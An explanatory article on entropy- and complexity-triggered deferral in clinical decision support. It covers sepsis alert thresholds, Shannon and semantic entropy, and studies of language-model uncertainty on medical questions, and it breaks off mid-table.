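# Entropy-Triggered Override in Clinical Decision Support: Flagging Unreliable Advice for Complex Patients

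## What the design does and the argument for it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk estimate or an alert about a particular patient. *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* (Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues, 2020) describes its purpose as helping physicians make better decisions, which should improve patient outcomes. The software is sometimes wrong, and an ordinary system presents its wrong advice in the same form as its correct advice.

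Entropy-triggered override is a design for distinguishing reliable advice from unreliable advice before the clinician acts. Alongside the advice, the system computes a score for how doubtful the advice is, or for how complex the patient is, meaning how many conditions, drugs and interactions bear on the decision. When the score is high, the system lowers the confidence it displays, or withholds the advice and requires the clinician to decide. Entropy is a number that is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers and zero when it puts all of it on one answer. "Entropy-triggered override" is not an established name, but machine learning researchers study the withholding step as abstention, deferral or selective prediction.

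### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes the kind of patient the design is for. A few years earlier, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment, and the hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids at once. Hart then saw that she had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, used to clean the blood by machine when the kidneys cannot. He warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead,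 which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but its spokesperson called AI a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

The details vary between accounts. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which carries an earlier Associated Press report, the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. Neither account reports whether she had sepsis, so the alert may have been right even if the standard dose of fluid was wrong for her.

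A flag that measured only doubt about the diagnosis might therefore have stayed off. To help Hart, the software would have needed to register that the woman was on dialysis and link that to the treatment the alert was about to trigger. Whether it could register the dialysis depends on what was in her record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown, so nobody outside the hospital can say what data it used. One widely used sepsis model uses diagnoses, laboratory values, drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and a model of that kind could detect dialysis from an earlier visit. But a patient who has just arrived by ambulance may have almost no record, and then only someone standing next to her can see the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley,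 told Scientific American that models will never have all the data the clinician has, such as how patients walk and how they answer questions.

The second part, connecting dialysis with fluids, has more to do with the patient's complexity than with the model's uncertainty. A trigger that counts conditions and drugs is more likely to flag this woman's case than one that measures only the model's confidence about sepsis.

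### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A sepsis alert is usually based on a numerical risk score. Epic, a health-records company, sells a model that calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's data every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count that 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a patient's score reaches it.

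Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran this model silently, with no clinician seeing the scores, over 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They used a threshold of 25. Sepsis followed in 1,049 stays, and their results divide the stays roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
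| Score reached 25 | 650 (true positives) | about 3,800 (false positives) |
| Score stayed below 25 | 399 (false negatives) | about 27,100 (true negatives) |

A false positive is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition, and here there were about six false alerts for every true one. A false negative is a missed case, where a patient has the condition but gets no alert. A lower threshold would have caught some of the 399 missed cases but added to the 3,800 false alerts, and a higher one would have had the opposite effect. False alerts can lead to unneeded treatment. Missed cases can delay treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality associated with each hour of delay in treating sepsis.

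A given score also means different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Across the four health systems in their study, 13% to 26% of the patients who crossed the threshold had sepsis.

Most such alerts are false, but that alone does not make them unreliable, because they still give useful information about a rare condition. Sepsis followed in 3.3% of all the Boston stays and in 14.5% of those that crossed the threshold, so patients with an alert had more than four times the average risk. An entropy-triggered override has to find only the patients for whom the advice is worse than usual and bad enough that the clinician would do better without it.

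### Two meanings of "override"

Hospital staff already use "override" to mean something different, a clinician's dismissal of an alert, as when Hart refused to give the fluids. Clinicians often set advice aside, and their reasons are hard to recover afterwards. In an earlier series of studies that Kappen and colleagues describe, physicians received recommendations on preventing nausea after surgery and did not follow them for 34% of their patients. Kappen and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The physicians may have considered something about the patient that the tool did not include, or they may have been unable to tell whether the recommendation was right.

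In an entropy-triggered override, the software initiates the override, setting aside its own advice in favour of the clinician's judgement, so the clinician doesn't have to notice the problem first. Hart had to spot the catheter and then hold out against a senior colleague whose position the protocol supported. If the alert had included a warning that its advice might not suit a dialysis patient, that warning would have supported his objection from the start.

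### From patient data to handover

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman with heart failure, chronic lung disease and kidney disease, who takes eleven drugs, arrives at the hospital short of breath. Her problem is common and hard to untangle. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about patients much like her, using a model that separately scores three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose flare-ups leave patients breathless. She may have any combination of the three, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that drain fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Her other conditions complicate treatment, because diuretics can strain weak kidneys and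 steroids can make the body retain fluid, which a failing heart handles badly.

The process begins when her data arrive: age, vital signs, laboratory results, drug list, chest X-ray. The model turns them into its three probabilities.

Next the system computes a score for doubt or for complexity. Entropy measures doubt, so it is high for pneumonia if the predicted probability is near one half, and low for heart failure if that diagnosis is nearly certain. A complexity score is based on the patient, not the probabilities. With three chronic conditions and eleven drugs, she would score high on almost any such measure before the model had produced anything. The two kinds of score can therefore differ for her, in which case her treatment by the system depends on which one it uses.

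A third kind of score measures how unfamiliar the patient is. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a sepsis model called COMPOSER, which compares each new patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, COMPOSER gives no risk score and labels the case "indeterminate".

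The system then compares the score, which measures doubt about the advice, with the trigger's threshold. A separate threshold for the risk of sepsis determines whether the system produces a sepsis alert. A patient can be over either threshold without being over the other.

If the patient's score stays below the trigger's threshold, the clinician sees the advice as usual. If it goes over, the system either shows the advice with lowered confidence and a flag, or hands the decision over to the clinician. A handover can apply to some diagnoses and not others. In the version that Jabbour and colleagues tested, the screen could show a score for heart failure but display "the model defers to you" in place of the score for pneumonia. A system's coverage is the share of patients for whom it still gives advice, and every handover lowers it.

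It is less clear what the clinician should do at that point. COMPOSER labelled roughly 20% of its hourly assessments indeterminate among patients without sepsis and 8% among those with it. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the label with cutting false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models, though COMPOSER also differed from those models in other ways, which may explain part of the reduction. They acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how a user should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. If the 78-year-old's results show a blank next to pneumonia, the clinician must still decide whether to order another test, start antibiotics as a precaution, or wait.

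A system can also handle uncertain cases with more computation instead of referring them to a clinician. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER's successor, which takes this approach in two San Diego emergency departments. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis ranks among the five likeliest explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In live use, the new system caught about 71% of sepsis cases, the same as the original COMPOSER, but 58% of its alarms were correct, compared with 25% for the original.

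Designs closer to this one exist under other names. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts death from sepsis and flags a patient for clinician review when the information it has is not enough to predict whether the patient will survive. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a framework that requires human review of AI judgements in a "Gray Zone".

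### The argument in five premises

Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria support deferral to humans, calling it a "first-class safety mechanism" in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, a phrase that Jabbour and colleagues quote and question. KevinMD's commentary *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026) makes a similar case, citing UpToDate Expert AI, a clinical question-answering tool that reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions in another *Nature Medicine* study. The commentary argues that a standard benchmark would count those refusals as failures, even though they might make patients safer. However, the 19% figure does not show that the tool declined the right questions, since a tool that refused at random could reach the same figure.

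Spelled out, the case for the design needs five things to be true:

1. Advice is less reliable in complex patients.
2. A score that the system computes at the time can pick out the unreliable advice.
3. A flag or a handover makes clinicians judge for themselves.
4. Their judgement is then better than the advice.
5. The added burden does not cancel the gain.

The first two are easy to confuse. Tuttle and colleagues found that among patients without sepsis, the Epic model would have raised a false alert for about a third of those over 69, against fewer than one in a hundred of those under 34. Age is only a rough proxy for complexity, and even if the pattern holds for complexity too, it describes a group. The system has to identify the particular patients whose advice is wrong, because a trigger that fires for every complex patient would also withhold a great deal of good advice.

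Premise 3 is about clinicians' behaviour, and the worry behind it is automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. Simulations of handover usually assume that clinicians whose software withholds its advice will decide exactly as they would without the software. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians and found that it did not fully hold.

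Premise 4 requires only that clinicians be more accurate than the software on the flagged patients, which they could be even if they are less accurate on average. But they could also find the same patients hard for the same reasons, in which case handing over the decision would not prevent the errors. Kappen and colleagues give a reason to expect clinicians to do better. They argue that software copes well with uncertainty, where it can put a probability on what is missing, but badly with ambiguity, where nobody can. An atypical symptom is ambiguous, and so is a patient's own wavering about the risks of a drug. Physicians handle such cases by recognising a familiar pattern in the whole situation. This argument is theoretical, and it also casts doubt on premise 2, because a score that the system derives from its own probabilities may miss the ambiguity that calls for a human.

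The burden in premise 5 is partly the time each flag takes and partly alert fatigue, in which clinicians attend less to alerts after seeing many unhelpful ones. The size of the burden depends on how many patients like the 78-year-old a ward admits.

Hart's case illustrates premise 4 well but is weak evidence for it. He examined the patient, knew something that the protocol did not allow for, and had a physician's agreement. But a magazine has little reason to write about a nurse who refused a correct alert. Without knowing how often that happens, we cannot tell from his story whether letting bedside clinicians make such decisions would help more patients than it harmed.

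## Entropy as a measure of a model's doubt

A trigger has to fire before anyone knows whether the advice is right. Entropy suits that purpose because a system can compute it from probabilities that its model has already produced. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined it in 1948 as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Σ means adding up the terms for all the possible outcomes. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

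Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, which leaves 0.1 for no pneumonia. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. At a probability of 0.97 the entropy falls to 0.194 bits, and at 0.55 it rises to 0.993, close to the maximum of 1 bit. A probability of 0.03 also gives 0.194 bits, because the probability of no pneumonia is then 0.97.

With only two outcomes, entropy indirectly measures how far the probability lies from 0.5. It falls as the probability moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so a rule that flags every prediction with entropy above 0.469 bits flags the same patients as a rule that flags every probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

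Entropy adds information beyond the probability of the leading diagnosis only when there are three or more possible outcomes. A model that splits its probability equally between pneumonia and heart failure has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives 50% to pneumonia and 25% each to heart failure and COPD has an entropy of 1.5 bits, although its highest probability is also 50%.

In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021) built a trigger of this kind for sleep recordings. Their software assigns each short segment of a night's sleep to one of five stages. It flags the segment for a clinician when the entropy exceeds 1 bit, the value for two equally likely stages with almost no probability on the other three. This cut-off is easy to explain but has odd effects, because entropy measures how widely the model has spread its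 probability, which isn't quite the same as how likely its best answer is to be wrong. The software flags a segment with 80% on one stage and 5% on each of the others (1.12 bits), but not a segment split 52 to 48 between two stages (just under 1 bit).

Across 20 recordings, the trigger flagged between 18% and 81% of segments, with higher shares in patients with more severe sleep apnoea. Replacing every flagged segment with the correct stage raised average agreement with the reference scoring from 0.55 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting randomly chosen segments would also raise agreement, but the flags found errors better than chance, since correcting about 40% of the segments removed about 60% of the shortfall from perfect agreement.

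Clinicians who actually reviewed the flagged segments did not achieve that gain. Average agreement after their review was 0.54, and for one patient it fell from 0.55 to 0.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that human scorers are also unsure about these segments.

### Noise in the case and ignorance in the model

A model can predict a 0.5 probability of pneumonia for two reasons. The patient's data may be compatible with either answer, so that fifty of a hundred patients with identical results would have pneumonia. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and extra training cannot remove it. Alternatively, the training data may have included too few similar patients for the model to learn the answer. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it.

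A single probability cannot separate noise from ignorance, but the predictions of several models can. Imagine four models that all give a patient a 0.5 chance of sepsis, and another four that give 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98. Both sets average 0.5, so the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit either way. The difference appears when the system also computes the entropy of each model separately and takes the mean:

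| Predictions of the four models | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the single models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

The average entropy of the individual models estimates the noise. Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves the disagreement between the models, which estimates the uncertainty from what they haven't learned. If all four models give sepsis a probability of 0.5, they don't disagree, and all the entropy counts as noise. Disagreement is high when two models give a probability near 1 and the other two near 0, because they have learned different rules from their training data and those rules give different results for this patient.

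Developers have two common ways of getting several predictions. In an ensemble, they train the same kind of neural network several times, from different random starting values or on different samples of patients, and run every copy on each new case. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it uses a single trained network. The system runs that network repeatedly on the same patient, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. If the answer barely changes, the prediction does not depend much on any particular part of the network.

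This distinction seems to favour handing a case to a clinician when the models disagree. If all the models give a probability of 0.5 because the test results are ambiguous, a clinician with the same results would be just as uncertain, and another test would help more than another opinion. But a clinician who has treated many similar patients may know the answer when the models disagree because such patients were rare in their training data.

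But what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. If they omit the Nevada patient's dialysis catheter, every model in an ensemble could give an uncertain prediction, even though the nurse could resolve the case by looking at her. Disagreement between models also only partly measures what they failed to learn. Models trained on the same hospital's records can have the same gaps, and if four models all wrongly predict 0.02, they show almost no entropy and no disagreement.

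### Semantic entropy for language models

A language model writes its answer in words, which makes the possible outcomes hard to list. "Heart failure" and "the heart isn't pumping properly" are different strings with the same meaning. If a system computed entropy over the strings, a model that was certain of the diagnosis but varied its phrasing would appear uncertain.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, solved this by computing entropy over meanings. Their method has three steps:

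1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and take the entropy over the groups.

A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is asked ten times why the 78-year-old woman is breathless and, in varying words, gives heart failure as the cause six times, pneumonia three times and COPD once. The semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. If all ten answers gave heart failure in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero, but counting each wording as a separate outcome would give 3.32 bits.

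Semantic entropy targets errors that change from run to run. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a language model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They scored the method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wording.

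The result depends on how the method groups the answers. In one of their examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and so overestimated the model's uncertainty about the date. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) replaces the judgement about implication with distances between numerical representations of the answers, so that a person can inspect the groups. This version performs about as well.

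Semantic entropy also does not separate noise from ignorance, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Even a well-informed model should vary its answer when the symptoms fit several diseases. Later designs sometimes do not account for this. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that sends a case for further review when the semantic entropy of its sampled diagnoses passes a threshold, and treats high values as epistemic uncertainty.

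### Medical tests of semantic entropy

The largest test in a single specialty used exam questions for British obstetricians and gynaecologists. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues asked the 2024 model GPT-4o each of 1,670 questions ten times. It got about half of them right. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, while perplexity, a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own wording, reached 0.62.

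Three specialists then checked a random sample of 105 questions, on which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97. They also found that the answers had been grouped entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions. In the rest, at least one group mixed different meanings or two groups had the same meaning. The AUROC was still high because complete agreement was informative even when the finer groupings were wrong. The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the specialists judged the model right on about 90% of the questions where all ten answers fell into one group, and on about 11% where there were two groups. The sample is small, and the AUROC of 0.76 comes from the full set, which a language model marked.

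When Penny-Dimri and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, accuracy stayed the same but the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Less random sampling hides some of the model's doubt, so a threshold chosen at one temperature would not carry over to another.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested the whole trigger, including withholding answers, in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*. They asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and discarded the questions whose answers had an entropy above about 1 bit. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the system answered only 334 questions. The extra runs cost about 72 cents per question and would take about six seconds in parallel.

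Much of that gain came from dropping difficult kinds of question. Of the 706 questions, 500 came from a public benchmark divided equally among questions about scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. GPT-4o answered 81.6% of the scan-type questions correctly but only 13.6% of those about abnormalities. The filter kept 114 of the 125 scan-type questions and 11 of the 125 about abnormalities, and accuracy on the benchmark rose from 59% to 79%. If it had kept the same number from each category but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 73%. A fixed rule against answering questions about abnormalities would capture part of this benefit without using entropy, but it would also remove the questions for which a radiologist most needs help.

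On the 206 diagnostic cases, which are closer to clinical work, GPT-4o was 34% accurate before filtering. After filtering, it answered 29 cases and got 48% of them right, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Two broader comparisons had different results for how well semantic entropy works. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several measures of doubt on 1,810 written clinical questions in eleven specialties. Semantic entropy was the strongest overall across ten openly available models, though its reliability varied with the specialty and the type of question. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. In that comparison, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 across models, and for most models it did worse than a simpler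 score, the probability of the chosen option in a single run.

Fazla and colleagues also found that the measures of doubt were least useful where the model was least accurate. Their most accurate model answered 69% of questions about MRI scans correctly, and its measured doubt predicted its errors there fairly well. On microscope images of tissue, it answered only 32% correctly, and none of the eight measures was much help in predicting its errors. This counts against premise 2, because a trigger is most valuable for patients the model handles badly.

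### Other uses of entropy in medicine

Entropy can also describe a doctor's doubt and how much a clinical finding reduces it. *Entropy removal of clinical features* (Samadian, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calculates this reduction as the entropy when the doctor knows only how common the disease is, minus the average entropy once the doctor knows whether the finding is present. If half of all patients have the disease and a test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, the average entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the test removes 53% of the uncertainty.

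Samadian and colleagues calculated how much diagnostic uncertainty each of 405 findings from 23 published reviews removed. Nearly half removed less than 20%. Knowing that a patient was male removed 0.41% of the uncertainty about haemorrhagic stroke, a bleed in the brain. The change in the heart's output after a fluid infusion removed 68% of the uncertainty about hypovolaemia, a shortage of circulating blood, and an eye ultrasound removed nearly all of the uncertainty about a detached retina. They assessed each finding separately, although doctors combine many.

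These figures are averages over patients, and a good test can raise the entropy for an individual. If the same 90% test is positive for a disease that affects 3% of patients, the probability of disease rises from 3% to about 22%, and the entropy rises from 0.194 bits to 0.756. The doctor is better informed but less certain, and an entropy trigger would be more likely to fire after this useful result than before it. High entropy therefore does not by itself show that the advice has got worse.

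Entropy can also drop when a misleading finding concentrates the probabilities on the wrong disease. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how language models gather clinical evidence, therefore scores each finding separately on how much it concentrates the model's probabilities and how much it raises the probability of the reference diagnosis.

The entropy of a heartbeat or another body signal is a different quantity from the entropy of a model's prediction. Measures such as sample entropy take a series of readings, such as the intervals between heartbeats, and estimate how often stretches that start alike continue alike. A very regular series has low entropy. A healthy heart varies its rhythm, so low entropy can indicate illness, and in newborns it can precede a diagnosis of sepsis. A sepsis model could use heartbeat entropy as an input, but that value would describe the patient's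 body, so the system would still have to compute the entropy of the model's prediction separately. A trigger that fired on high heartbeat entropy would tend to flag the healthier patients.

### Wrong answers with low entropy

An entropy trigger cannot catch errors that the model makes with confidence, and such errors are easy to make when a condition is uncommon. In the Boston evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, sepsis followed in 14.5% of the stays that crossed the alert threshold and in about 1.5% of those that did not. If the model reported these rates as its probabilities, each alert would have an entropy of about 0.60 bits and each non-alert about 0.11 bits. A trigger set between the two values would flag every alert, including the 650 correct ones, but none of the 399 missed cases, because those were all non-alerts.

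Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar problem in real predictions. They tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients and withhold a prediction when its entropy is too high. The models often had high entropy when they were right and low entropy when they were wrong, particularly for the rarer conditions. One model that combined health records with chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.739 when it withheld no predictions. Withholding the high-entropy predictions should have raised this figure, but the average over a range of thresholds was 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the models' probabilities, and that better probabilities would make entropy more useful.

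The equivalent failure in a language model is giving the same wrong answer every time. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports entropy over 500 runs per case and warns that lower entropy indicates consistency, not accuracy. This distinction is easy to miss once a system converts entropy into a confidence score. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how patients' identity affects a model's medical answers, divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1. Ten identical answers therefore give a confidence of 1, whether they are right or wrong.

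Wienholt and colleagues show an example from radiology in which GPT-4o confidently gave the wrong type of scan and the filter did not block the answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such cases in a small Qwen model answering trivia questions. A large share of its answers had a semantic entropy near zero, and these included both correct and wrong ones. No threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones with the same score. For another small model on biomedical questions, the entropy measures could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused almost every question.

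Larger models may not solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. They tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues in today's much larger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors. The questions covered general science and trivia, so the trend may differ in medicine.

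Tan and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying ones. This contrast is not very surprising, because semantic entropy measures only variation and they selected the repeated errors for having none.

A second model from another developer will often reveal an error that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Phillips and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict from the language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Combining the classifier with entropy improved most results, but not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The classifier also needs a supply of questions with known answers.

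Entropy can also be low when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A sepsis model might be trained on people with working kidneys, in whom a high level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, often signals sudden organ damage. A dialysis patient's creatinine may be far above anything in the training data even when the patient is stable. The model extends the pattern it learned and predicts sepsis with near certainty, so the entropy is low. An ensemble may not help, because every copy has learned the same pattern and extends it in the same direction. COMPOSER's separate comparison with stored patients targets this problem directly, since it measures how familiar the data are, regardless of how confident the prediction is.

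In a related test with ordinary images, Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, yet average doubt rarely rose and sometimes fell. The models mostly chose one of the remaining wrong options with as much confidence as before.

Something similar could happen to the 78-year-old if her breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, which is not one of the three causes her model scores. The model might give pneumonia, heart failure and COPD a probability of 5% each. Each prediction could be correct and have an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so no flag would appear to suggest another cause.

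## Patient complexity as a sign of unreliable advice

An entropy trigger would not flag the 78-year-old woman whose breathlessness came from a blood clot. A complexity score could, because it does not depend on the model's probabilities. But the flag helps only if advice is less reliable for patients like her, which is premise 1. The evidence supports the narrower claim that language models get worse as questions get harder and records get longer. Whether the number of conditions or drugs matters depends on the model and the task.

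### Measuring complexity from a record

The simplest measure is a count of chronic diseases, which software can take from the diagnosis list. The 78-year-old scores three. A weighted index gives each disease points for how strongly it predicts an outcome, usually death, and adds up the points. The Charlson Comorbidity Index and the Cambridge Multimorbidity Score, which covers 37 conditions in British general practice records, both work this way. *Creating a Modified Version of the Cambridge Multimorbidity Score to Predict Mortality* gives weights of 0.50 for heart failure, 0.66 for COPD and 0.13 for chronic kidney disease, so the woman would score 1.29. Someone whose only condition was a recent cancer would score almost as much, at 1.19.

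A count of active drugs also reflects possible interactions, since eleven drugs make 55 pairs. Frailty scores estimate how badly an illness would affect the patient. Some need a full examination, but the Hospital Frailty Risk Score needs only diagnosis codes. It predicts death and readmission modestly, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68 according to *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults*. Rate of change can be measured as the difference between a patient's last two results on the same blood test. It can be high in a patient who has a single disease but is deteriorating fast, even though every count would score that patient as simple.

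Weighting diseases adds little to a plain count when predicting death. Velek, Splinter and colleagues (2026), in *Counting co-occurring diseases to predict mortality is as accurate as multimorbidity indices*, compared seven indices with a count of ten diseases among older people in Rotterdam. They used the C-statistic, which is the same as the AUROC when the outcome is whether someone died. No index differed from the count by more than 0.02. Age and sex alone reached 0.72 to 0.85, and adding the count raised these values by only 0.02 to 0.05.

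An index can also lose much of its accuracy in a new population. The Cambridge score had a C-index (the same measure, adapted to follow-up over time) of 0.82 when its developers tested it on deaths within five years. Harrison, Ip and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and external validation of the Cambridge Multimorbidity Score*, tested it on 111,898 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study, and got 0.65. A plain count of the same conditions got 0.64. The volunteers were healthier than the original patients, and their narrower age range (40 to 69, compared with 21 to 95) probably explains part of the fall. The score's predicted risks also matched the volunteers' actual risks poorly, and Harrison and colleagues advise recalibrating it for populations like this.

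All these figures are about predicting death, but a trigger has to predict errors in advice. A patient with advanced cancer and an obvious pneumonia may be very likely to die yet easy to diagnose.

Clinicians mean something different by a complex case. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, asked ten specialists in Salt Lake City to describe a recent difficult case. The cases were hard because the clinical picture didn't fit a familiar pattern, information was missing or contradictory, or the doctors felt pressure from fear, liability or disagreement with colleagues. The patient's other serious conditions were one factor among many. A disease count would miss most of these factors. COMPOSER comes closer because it compares each new patient with stored ones and so also looks for cases that don't fit a known pattern.

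In a paper on intensive care, *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) apply complexity to the problem the software has to solve. They call a problem complex when the patient's conditions affect one another, change quickly, do more harm together than separately, and respond unpredictably to treatment. Of these features, only the speed of change is easy to compute from a patient's record.

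Vinnakota and colleagues give two examples, both involving patients on a ventilator. Checking on an X-ray whether the breathing tube is in the right place is simple. Adjusting the ventilator to lower the risk of death within 90 days is very complex, partly because it depends on things missing from the data, such as how much risk the team will accept. They argue that decision support is most useful in the "goldilocks" zone between these extremes, and they support this with hypothetical cases and earlier literature rather than new measurements. The examples also show a problem with any trigger that uses a disease count, because one patient may need both decisions and the count would be the same for each.

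### Harder questions and longer records

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the question affected model performance while keeping the patients the same. Two of Anthropic's Claude models used the hospital records of 25 patients to answer questions for a US registry of heart procedures. Two trained staff members answered the same questions and agreed with each other about 98% of the time. The staff had already sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning they needed.

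The models were right 96.1% of the time on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, 76.6% on questions of clinical interpretation, and 62.0% on the timing of events, though the timing category had only four questions. They always identified high blood pressure correctly, but gave the right reason for the visit to the catheterisation laboratory only 12% of the time. Since the answers came from the same 25 records, differences between patients cannot explain the gap. Matheson and colleagues used the stronger model for the more complex questions, so a single model might have shown an even larger gap.

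In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues found a similar decline among patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors may treat for decades. Their system, which searches a patient's record step by step, answered 469 questions about 100 patients, and they compared its answers with the consensus of specialists. It matched the consensus on 86.1% of questions that needed one fact from one document, 79.5% of those that needed events from different times, and 65.1% of those that required applying clinical criteria across many documents.

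The decline looks different once the errors are sorted by severity. A senior haematologist reviewed every mismatch from one run of the system:

| Type of question | Questions | Mismatches | Acceptable or ambiguous answers | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 200 | 33 | 9 | 14 (7.0%) |
| Events over time | 179 | 46 | 12 | 12 (6.7%) |
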